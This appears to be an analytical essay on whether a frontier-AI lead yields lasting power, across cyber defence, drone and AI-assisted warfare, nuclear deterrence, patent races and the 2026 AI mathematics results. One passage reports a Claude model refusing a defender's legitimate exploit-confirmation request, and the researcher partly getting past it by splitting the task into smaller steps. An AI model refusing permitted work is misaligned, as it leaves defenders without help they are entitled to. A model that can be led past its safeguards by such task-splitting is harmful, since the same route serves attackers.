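Project Glasswing clearly helped defenders find flaws, and maintainers have fixed many. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, had received over a thousand fixes in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

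That is what a successful head start would look like, but other explanations are possible. Maintainers had many AI tools besides Mythos Preview by then, so Project Glasswing can't be credited with all the fixes. Attackers may also not have needed new flaws while so many old weaknesses remained open. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later involved those old weaknesses. Giving software makers early access does little to close them, because a forgotten password leaves a company vulnerable even if its software has no flaws.

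How much an early lead helps defenders depends heavily on how fast they can fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 300 flaws in a program at the start, the maintainers can fix ten a week, and attackers get a similar model after 20 weeks, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. The maintainers will have fixed 200 flaws by then, leaving 100 that attackers could find. If they could fix 15 a week, none of the 300 would be left. A better model that found 600 flaws at the start would not have helped, because the maintainers would still have fixed only 200.

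Models can speed up this work too. Many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes and check new code before release. But maintainers still have to decide whether to trust a fix, and users have to install it. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws. In December, the agency asked them to update systems connected to the internet within hours. Yet most of the British businesses in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of doing so even within two weeks.

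Some defenders gained more from open-weight models than from privileged access to frontier models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way criminals can.

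Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. When Provos asked a Claude model to build an exploit to confirm how serious a flaw was, it refused. Provos partly succeeded by splitting the task into smaller steps, and argues that a criminal using an unrestricted open-weight model would not face such refusals. Developers have to weigh how much refusals hinder defenders against how much answering such requests would help attackers with few skills.

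Anthropic used its lead for defence, but an intelligence agency with the same model in April could have kept thousands of flaws secret for its own use. GPT-5.5 was close behind, so the agency would soon have lost its exclusive ability to find them. But fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fixed when Anthropic announced the model, and if an agency had not reported them, maintainers would have had to find the rest themselves. A lead of a few weeks in finding flaws could therefore have given an attacker months to use them.

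## Better weapons against more weapons

A hacker can copy a working exploit for nothing, but an army has to build every drone and missile it uses. A country with adequate AI may therefore beat one with the best AI by building more weapons. Two simple laws from the First World War are still useful for comparing the quality and quantity of weapons.

### Lanchester's laws

In 1915 and 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently worked out how two forces wear each other down. Suppose one side has A units, each of which disables α enemy units an hour, and the other has B units that each disable β. If every unit can aim at any enemy, as soldiers with rifles often can, the first side loses βB units an hour and the second loses αA. During such a battle, the quantity

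αA² − βB²

stays constant. The first side wins if it is positive, and the sides are equal if it is zero. This is the *square law*. Numbers count so heavily because a bigger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

The *linear law* applies when each fighter can face only one opponent at a time, as with spearmen in close ranks, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. Extra units help less here because they either wait their turn or give the enemy more to hit. The sides are evenly matched when αA = βB.

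Under the square law, 100 units that are each four times as effective as the enemy's match 200 ordinary units, because 4 × 100² = 200². Under the linear law they match 400. The choice of law can change which side wins. Against 300 ordinary units, the 100 better ones lose under the square law, with 224 of the enemy surviving, but win under the linear law with 25 of their own left. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise for modern war, which would make the 100 units equal to about 250 ordinary ones.

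The laws also show how much a better weapon is worth. Under the square law, an army with a fixed budget gains from making each unit four times as effective only if the price per unit less than doubles. Under the linear law, it gains as long as the price less than quadruples. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a country can load a better model onto its drones without having to buy fewer of them, unless the model needs a more expensive chip.

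Lanchester's equations leave out much of what decides real battles, including terrain, supplies, surprise, reinforcements and the choice to retreat. Robert Helmbold, who analysed battles fought since 1600, found that the ratio of the forces was a poor guide to who won.

The equations also ignore interception, which matters a great deal for drones and missiles. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* combines them with Wayne Hughes's equations for missile battles between warships, in which the number of missiles that get through is the number fired minus the number the defenders can shoot down. If the defenders can stop 90, an attack with 100 missiles gets 10 through and an attack with 200 gets 110 through, so doubling the attack does eleven times the damage. But if better AI lets the defenders stop 100, the attack with 100 fails completely.

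AI can improve an army's performance in its weapons, command posts and laboratories. In a weapon, it may steer a drone or recognise a tank, and has to run on a small, cheap chip. In a command post, it helps officers choose targets and plan strikes, and can draw on a whole data centre. In a laboratory, it helps engineers design the next weapon. Adequate AI may be enough for the drone even if the laboratory needs something better.

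### The argument for precise mass

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls the use of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers *precise mass*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he argues that recent fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Middle East shows that the character of war has already changed.

Accurate long-range strikes used to require missiles or aircraft that only rich countries could afford in quantity. Iran's Shahed-136 drone, which appeared in 2022, cost around $35,000 and could fly more than 900 miles. Russia quickly acquired the technology and by autumn 2024 was launching over 1,100 such drones a week. Iran relied on drones when the United States and Israel attacked it in 2026. According to *Iran and the New Arithmetic of War* (2026), the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and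 246 missiles in eight days. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, expect precise mass, the use of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers, to become a regular feature of war.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, apply the argument to AI and criticise the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on how much compute it was trained with. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, rather than the billions in a typical language model, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Somebody in China has assembled a dataset, Zhousidun, for training a small model to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie think such narrow systems, which recognise targets, combine sensor data or check what a strike has hit, matter more in war than frontier language models.

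This argument rests on exchange ratios. If a drone costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a vehicle costing millions, the poorer side can win a war of attrition without matching its enemy's technology. Countries like the United States, with a small number of very expensive ships and aircraft, have the most to lose.

The examples support only part of this argument, because they show that small models are useful on the battlefield but give little evidence of how much a larger model would add in planning or design. Gupta and Reddie mainly criticize US export policy, and they accept that compute still matters.

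### What drones have done in Ukraine

Seven companies in Ukraine made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, which pilots fly into targets using the drone's camera. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts FPV production for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. In July, President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year, with a target of 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

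Drones have also had large effects on the battlefield. Molloy reports that small drones cause about 80% of Russian casualties and account for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Most of these numbers come from Ukraine, which is at war and wants foreign money for drones, so they may be somewhat too high. Still, Russia has changed how it fights. According to the Ukrainian report, the sheer number of drones put an end to assaults by groups of 30 to 50 soldiers.

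An attacker may have to lose most of its long-range drones for a few to get through. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes a study of Ukraine's strikes by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Ukraine often has to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences there before cruise missiles or larger drones can hit the target. The study estimates that about 10 of every 100 to 150 drones arrive, according to dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones*. Ukrainian officials estimated that 5% of Russia's drones got through in the first quarter of 2025 and about 15% from April to June, according to Petriv's *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*.

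| Attacks | Cost of one drone | Share that arrive | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, on well-defended targets | $20,000 to $80,000 | about 10% | $200,000 to $800,000 |
| Russian, January to March 2025 | about $35,000 | 5% | $700,000 |
| Russian, April to June 2025 | about $35,000 | 15% | $230,000 |

The Russian costs assume that each drone cost as much as the original Shahed. On these figures, tripling the share of drones that arrived helped Russia as much as tripling production would have. The improvement may have come more from tactics and larger attacks than from better technology, but it shows that the number of drones alone doesn't determine the result.

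Cheap weapons can also be used for defence. A photo caption in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) gives the price of one type of interceptor drone as under $2,000. At that price, Ukraine could send 17 interceptors after one $35,000 attack drone and still spend less than Russia. Having many cheap weapons therefore doesn't always favour the attacker, and both sides have to keep producing them.

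Experts disagree about whether other countries should copy Ukraine. The RUSI Journal's *Precise Mass in Action* finds that current long-range drones can have a strategic impact. Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, warns in Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* that Western armies should not depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does. An army with plenty of aircraft and artillery may have better uses for its money. Nadia Schadlow argues in a Hoover Institution essay that a low price is not enough, because an army also has to deliver, replace and adapt its weapons quickly.

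### Jamming and AI in the drone

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, so an enemy can jam it with a strong enough signal on the same frequency. In 2023, most of these drones used two main frequency bands. Molloy reports that they now use frequencies from around 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so each side needs far more jammers. Some drones avoid jamming by unwinding a thin optical fibre behind them that carries the pilot's commands.

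On other drones, the pilot picks a target and a small AI model on board follows it for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Each drone flies only once, so an army with a hit rate of 75% needs only a fifth as many drones as one with 15% to score the same number of hits. The quality of the AI therefore matters a lot here, but a model small enough to run on a drone can be good enough.

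Finding a target is harder than following one that a person has already chosen. In Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times, Maven, the US military's main targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The data are from 2024 or earlier, and newer systems may do much better. But a Ukrainian developer told the newspaper that automatic targeting still finds fewer than half the targets, because the enemy camouflages them. Better models should help, but the enemy will keep looking for new ways to hide.

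An edge in electronic warfare could also cancel an advantage in numbers quickly, because identical drones share the same weaknesses. If a jammer disables 90% of them, an army with 10,000 drones fights as if it had 1,000. A frontier model that analyses unfamiliar signals faster than the enemy can change them might be more useful than another drone factory. The advantage would last only until the enemy changed its radios or switched to fibre-optic or autonomous guidance.

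### Maven in the Iran war

The best recent test of AI in command is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven brings satellite images, radar and other intelligence together in one program, where staff can now plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets and rank ways to attack them. Anthropic's Claude, which was connected to the system, summarised documents.

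*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first wave. By July, the US commander reportedly told superiors that the target list was nearly exhausted.

Yet nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By the definition of power used here, the US had an overwhelming advantage in destroying targets but did not get the outcome it wanted. The war shows that an army can run out of useful targets before it runs out of capacity to strike them. It isn't strong evidence against the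 value of better AI, since air campaigns have often failed to make governments give in, and the US might have done worse without Maven.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, and accounts of the cause differed.

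Early reports attributed the error to people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and sources told Reuters (2026) that the military may have used outdated targeting data. Albergotti's sources said that human analysts had missed a school that appeared in public records, and that AI might have noticed it.

Later reports put more of the blame on haste. Three sources told CNN that commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The targeting software displayed these warnings. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises them as old intelligence,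 a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus nevertheless believes that a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts can all be partly true. Some people can fail to update a record, software can recommend a target based on it, and another person can approve the target. Faster planning makes this kind of error more likely if the number of people checking targets stays the same. Twenty teams with 24 hours to check 1,000 targets have about 29 minutes for each. If AI produces 5,000 targets, they have less than six minutes for each.

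A more capable language model could have helped if staff had used it to compare the database with public maps and recent images, but it wouldn't have helped much if they had used it only to plan faster. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want checks of this kind. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence so far that Maven has made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

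### Finding and stopping nuclear weapons

Large numbers of cheap drones can't replace a nuclear arsenal, so a qualitative edge may matter most in nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works if a country hit by a first strike can still destroy much of its attacker. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could speed up this trend by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for missile launchers and submarines.

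Speed matters because launchers move. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacker needs 18 minutes to spot it and fire, and the missile flies for 12 minutes. The launcher could be 20 kilometres away by the time the missile arrives. If each warhead can destroy a launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover the area. If AI cuts the 18 minutes to one minute, the attacker needs at least nine. Even if the attacker spotted the launcher and fired instantly, it would need at least eight, because the launcher could still move during the missile's flight. To need fewer, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight.

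An attacker also needs near-perfect results. Against 50 launchers, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each one would leave five intact on average and have about a 0.5% chance of destroying them all. At 99% per launcher, that chance rises to 61%, which still leaves a 39% risk of nuclear retaliation. No government can test such an attack beforehand, and the failures might not be independent, since one wrong assumption could spare many launchers at once.

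Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* that AI was unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence soon. Countries can respond to better tracking with decoys, more warheads and better-hidden forces. Edward Geist of RAND writes in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help the hiding side by creating false signals that confuse the attacker's sensors. Missile defence is also limited by the number of interceptors. However good its software is, an attacker with 100 interceptors can stop at most 100 retaliatory warheads, or fewer if some interceptors chase decoys.

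These replies are more convincing for Russia, which has thousands of warheads, than for a country with a few dozen. They also assume the weaker side has time to respond, which it may not have if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. Deterrence can become less stable even if nobody gains a reliable first strike. A government that fears such a strike may build more weapons, or put them on high alert and make an accidental launch more likely.

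### AI in weapons development

A frontier lead could matter more in designing weapons than in running them, because one good design can improve every unit an army builds. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the largest advantages to come from weapons design. Whether such a lead could let one country dominate all its rivals is a separate question.

The war in Ukraine shows the value of developing weapons quickly. Molloy reports that both sides now adapt in weeks instead of months or years. If a new drone works for eight weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, an army that then needs four weeks to field a replacement has effective drones 67% of the time, while one that needs 12 weeks has them 40% of the time. AI can shorten the design stage, but the army still has to test the new drone, retool factories and retrain pilots. If design takes two of the 12 weeks, even instant design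 would raise the figure only from 40% to 44%.

Good data may be as important as a good model. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine for access to battlefield data, which Powers says will help Britain develop AI-controlled drone swarms. Footage of real attacks shows how tanks look under camouflage and how drones behave when jammed, which a more capable model can't learn from the internet. Countries at war thus have an advantage over those that lead only in general AI. A country that is behind may also get a successful design from a partner, as Russia did when it acquired the Shahed drone's technology from Iran.

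### How armies use their weapons

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks how armies use their forces matters more than numbers or technology. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that firepower has been deadly enough since the First World War to destroy any army that moves in the open. Successful armies survive by spreading out, hiding, moving in small groups and coordinating infantry, tanks and artillery. He calls this the *modern system*. It takes a lot of training, and many armies can't do it well.

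On this view, better weapons mainly hurt armies that make mistakes. Suppose a weapon kills 20% of exposed soldiers in an hour. An unskilled army that exposes half of its soldiers loses 10%, while a skilled army that exposes a twentieth loses 1%. If a better weapon kills 40% of exposed soldiers, the losses rise to 20% and 2%. The skilled army still loses far fewer soldiers to the better weapon than the unskilled army loses to the older one. Biddle has used this reasoning to argue that advanced American weapons were devastating in the 1991 Gulf War partly because Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly.

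In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine and found more continuity with the world wars than revolutionary change. Ukraine has since begun making drones by the million, and Biddle's theory may understate their effect. A drone can search for a soldier who has taken cover from artillery, and Molloy reports that Ukrainian commanders get 86% of their targeting data from drones. If drones can find almost everyone, training in concealment will protect soldiers less than it used to.

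But Biddle would expect adaptations like Russia's retreat from large assault groups and Ukraine's organisational changes. Ukraine has created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems and formal careers for drone operators, neither of which existed when the invasion began. Another country could buy the same drones and load the same models onto them within months, but it would need much longer to train people to fly them, repair them and decide where to send them.

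## Races for discoveries and patents

If research rewards only the first to finish, even a small lead in AI could be worth a great deal, because a group that uses an adequate model and finds the answer a week late gets nothing. The second company to invent a drug may have no right to sell it, and the second mathematician to prove a theorem may get little credit. By contrast, an army that sees a rival's new drone can copy it and use it in the next battle.

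### Patents and priority

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Almost every country gives the patent to the first inventor to apply. A rival who independently makes the same invention but applies a day later gets no patent and may need the winner's permission to sell their own product.

Scientists compete for *priority*, the credit for making a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that this credit is the only property a scientist keeps in a discovery, since everyone can use the discovery once it is public. Merton later collected 264 cases in which people had made the same discovery independently. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why rewarding only the winner could be useful. Funders can't easily see how hard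 a scientist works, but they can see who published first, and finding something a second time adds little to what society knows. This reward system also pushes scientists to publish quickly, whereas a company that hopes to profit from a discovery may prefer to keep it secret.

### When a small lead decides a race

In Glenn Loury's model of a patent race (1979), each firm pays for its research at the start. The discovery then comes at a random time, sooner on average for firms that spent more. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms keep paying until somebody wins. More rivals make each firm spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. Nobody can be ahead in either model, because a firm that has searched for two years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started today.

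In a model by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), firms build up experience that brings the discovery closer. If the firms can watch each other, a tiny lead may be enough to make the follower quit, because the follower knows that the leader would match any extra effort. It would pay for the research and probably still lose. The follower stays in the race if it has a way to leapfrog the leader. For example, the leader may be slow to notice what the follower is doing, or a lucky early breakthrough could put the follower ahead.

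Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed how much luck matters in a race. In their 1985 model, effort brings certain progress, and a follower who is clearly behind gives up at once. In their 1987 model, progress is partly random, and the follower continues, but the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close. Suppose a discovery takes two steps and the leader has completed one. If both sides work equally fast from then on, the leader wins 75% of the time. If the leader works twice as fast as the follower, it wins 89% of the time.

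AI companies hide much of their progress, and their models sometimes improve in sudden jumps. Both make followers more likely to keep racing.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two teams are equally able and each finds the answer at a random time, as in Loury's model, but one team gets the necessary AI model earlier than the other. If the head start is T and the mean time to solve the problem is τ, the leader wins with probability

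1 − ½e^(−T/τ)

The leader first searches alone. The chance that it has found nothing when the follower starts is e^(−T/τ), and from then on each team is equally likely to win. The leader therefore loses only half of the races that it hasn't already won. With a head start of six months, its chances are:

| Mean time to solve (τ) | Against one follower | Against nine followers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 45% |
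| 6 months | 82% | 67% |
| 2 months | 97.5% | 96% |

The same lead helps more when research is faster, because the leader is more likely to finish before anyone else begins. Faster research also makes the number of followers matter less, so a large group using an older model can beat the leader to slow discoveries but rarely to quick ones. Against a thousand equally able followers, the leader would still have a 95% chance of finishing first when τ is two months, but only a 39% chance when τ is a year.

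These figures assume that the head start stays the same length while research speeds up. Only the ratio of T to τ matters, so if AI progress shortened both by the same factor, the leader would gain nothing. The formula also leaves out differences in resources. One follower that works nine times as fast as the leader reduces the leader's chance of winning as much as nine followers that work at the leader's speed.

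### What scooped scientists lose

The formula gives the chance of being first, which matters less if the runner-up is also rewarded. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose when another team publishes first, or "scoops" them. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive normally keeps a structure private until the paper about it comes out, so Hill and Stein could find cases in which two teams had independently deposited the same structure before either became public, and compare how the scooped team fared against the team that published first.

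Teams that lost the race did worse than the winners but still got some of the credit. In Hill and Stein's 2023 draft, scooped teams were 2.6% less likely to publish at all and 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. In the published version, scooped papers received 21% fewer citations. If the winning paper gets 100 citations, the scooped one gets 79, or 44% of their combined total. Over the next five years, scooped scientists published as many papers as the winners but received fewer citations. Low-ranked teams suffered a larger citation penalty than high-ranked ones.

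Scientists overestimate the penalty for being scooped. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the scientists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a scooped project to get 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the actual loss. This fear affects how they work. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists who must choose between improving a project and publishing before a competitor does. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most. In the data, teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster, and their work was of significantly lower quality.

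The study covers only teams that had finished a structure by the time they lost, not those that gave up earlier because they knew they were behind, so it can't show how often a lead deters rivals. Losing may also do less harm in protein structure research than in most races, because a second team's structure can confirm the first or add detail, while a second patent application for the same invention has no such value.

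### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, all by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, and that the same model had produced its September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rate most important. A computer had completely checked 42% of the proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

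A website tracks questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", though people had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) thinks the wave of AI solutions in the second half of 2026 has no precedent in the history of science.

The average result in OpenAI's release took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If three hours is the mean time the model needs for a problem it can solve, a company with one day of private access has a 99.98% chance of finishing first under the head-start formula. Others have little chance of solving such problems first until they get a similar model.

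Money was a much smaller obstacle than access to the model, which no university could buy. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the compute for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which a large university could afford.

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians, had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It made the request in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, and warned that the practice could create a "two-tier system". OpenAI says it is working to release the model and argues that testing unreleased models helps it build better tools for scientists.

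### How concentrated the credit was

Many of the best-known results came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had the Navier-Stokes proof and the October release. On 20 November, as djbinder recounts, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the important zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. In October, OpenAI's model had become the first to rule out a fixed part of the strip, a quarter of its width. Anthropic's proof overtook that partial result, which is the kind of leapfrogging that Fudenberg and colleagues described.

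Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) reports that Anthropic also solved a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for the most famous question in their field. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports advances by Google too. The leading companies could thus be ahead of everyone else while competing closely with each other.

People outside these companies could still do a lot with commercially available models. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's public GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that academics had built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. Reviewers judged this system generally less capable than the best model of December 2025,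 so open-weight models may be further behind in mathematical research than on most tests. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but a bigger budget clearly didn't make up for the weaker model.

It is also unclear who deserves the credit when a model does most of the research. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, reports that the institute hasn't decided who should get the prize in that case, because its rules are older than the technology. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, recommends that universities reward more kinds of work, including large collaborations. If departments start to value explaining and organising results as highly as finding them, researchers without the best model will have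 more ways to succeed.

### Publishing a discovery or keeping it secret

A published proof gives its discoverer prestige but no way to stop others from using it. OpenAI's rivals could read all 722 manuscripts on the day they appeared. Within four days, Leech and colleagues could point to follow-up work on the new result about the Riemann strip. Being first may bring OpenAI customers and talented employees, which are an indirect source of power. The October results offer little other power yet, since Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects practical uses once people understand the ideas in them.

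Until the leader publishes its results, only it can build on them. For example, one of OpenAI's proofs shows that no algorithm can tell which equations of a certain type have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an outsider would have had to find those first to produce the same proof.

Keeping a discovery secret is more valuable when the discovery can be used against someone. In early December, The Washington Post reported that technology companies were upgrading their encryption faster after the US National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished mathematical discovery made with AI. AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour. If such a discovery exists and breaks widely used encryption, its owner could read other people's messages for as long as they kept using that encryption.

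But when research is faster, rivals find a secret discovery sooner. Suppose the leader has a six-month head start, finds the answer first and keeps it secret. On average, the follower finds it about 14 months later when τ is a year, but only about six months later when τ is two months. A patent, by contrast, lasts just as long even if a rival would have made the same invention a week later. Rapid AI research therefore increases the value of a lead most where the winner can patent the result. Research that improves AI itself may be an important exception, because a company can use a secret improvement to make its next discovery sooner.

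### What AI users can patent

Mathematicians can't patent a proof, because US law treats mathematical formulas as abstract ideas. An inventor can sometimes patent a specific technical use of a formula. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human, not an AI, can be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners in November 2025 to treat AI as a tool, so people can still patent inventions they conceived with its help. A company that gets an invention from a single prompt, as OpenAI got most of its proofs, may struggle to name a person who conceived it.

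The leader also can't easily claim a whole field at once. The drug company Amgen described 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol and tried to patent every antibody that works the same way. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected the claim because others would have had to find the remaining antibodies by trial and error. AI might weaken this limit if it let a company describe thousands of working examples.

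Widely available AI could make patents harder to get. To be patentable, an invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If an AI model available to any chemist would suggest a molecule within minutes, an examiner could reasonably call that molecule obvious. The US patent office asked for public comments on this question in 2024. Treating such inventions as obvious would prevent the owners of ordinary models from patenting routine discoveries, but it might leave the owners of frontier models as the only ones who can find anything patentable.

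### Laboratories and trials

Drugs are the best test of whether an AI lead can become a lasting monopoly, because patents matter so much in that industry. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a lung disease treatment, and settled on the molecule after about 18 months. Results from a trial with 71 patients appeared in 2025, about four years later, and larger trials still had to follow. Better AI can shorten the search for a target and molecule, but it can't make patients respond to treatment faster.

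AI may also be better at avoiding dangerous molecules than at finding effective ones. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a much lower historical average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. Only ten of the drugs had completed the second phase, and the data end in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

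The first company to identify a molecule can still patent it long before clinical trials end. Its rivals then have to find a different molecule for the same disease, which they often do. The first statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reached the US market in 1987. Lipitor, a rival's statin, arrived ten years later and became the best-selling drug in the world.

Suppose two companies have different molecules for one disease, and one company starts six months ahead. If the time each needs for laboratory work and trials varies with a standard deviation of 18 months, the leader finishes first only 59% of the time. If the follower can save a year by recruiting patients faster, the leader's chance falls to 41%. These figures assume that both drugs work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If each company has an independent 10% chance of success, both succeed in only one of every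 19 races that produce a drug, and the order in which they started makes no difference in the other 18. A company that can afford to test five molecules has a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, so money for trials may be worth more than getting the best AI six months before a competitor.

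## Whether a temporary lead can become permanent

Most advantages from better AI are temporary, because rivals copy a new weapon or maintainers fix an exploited flaw. The dominance doctrine predicts an exception if AI can do AI research, because the leader might use it to get so far ahead that nobody ever catches up.

### What would count as decisive

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than winning a war or leading a market.

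An actor can also have a huge lead and let it lapse. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Amadori and colleagues describe how an AI leader could keep its lead by using threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. Bostrom calls the outcome a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own existence.

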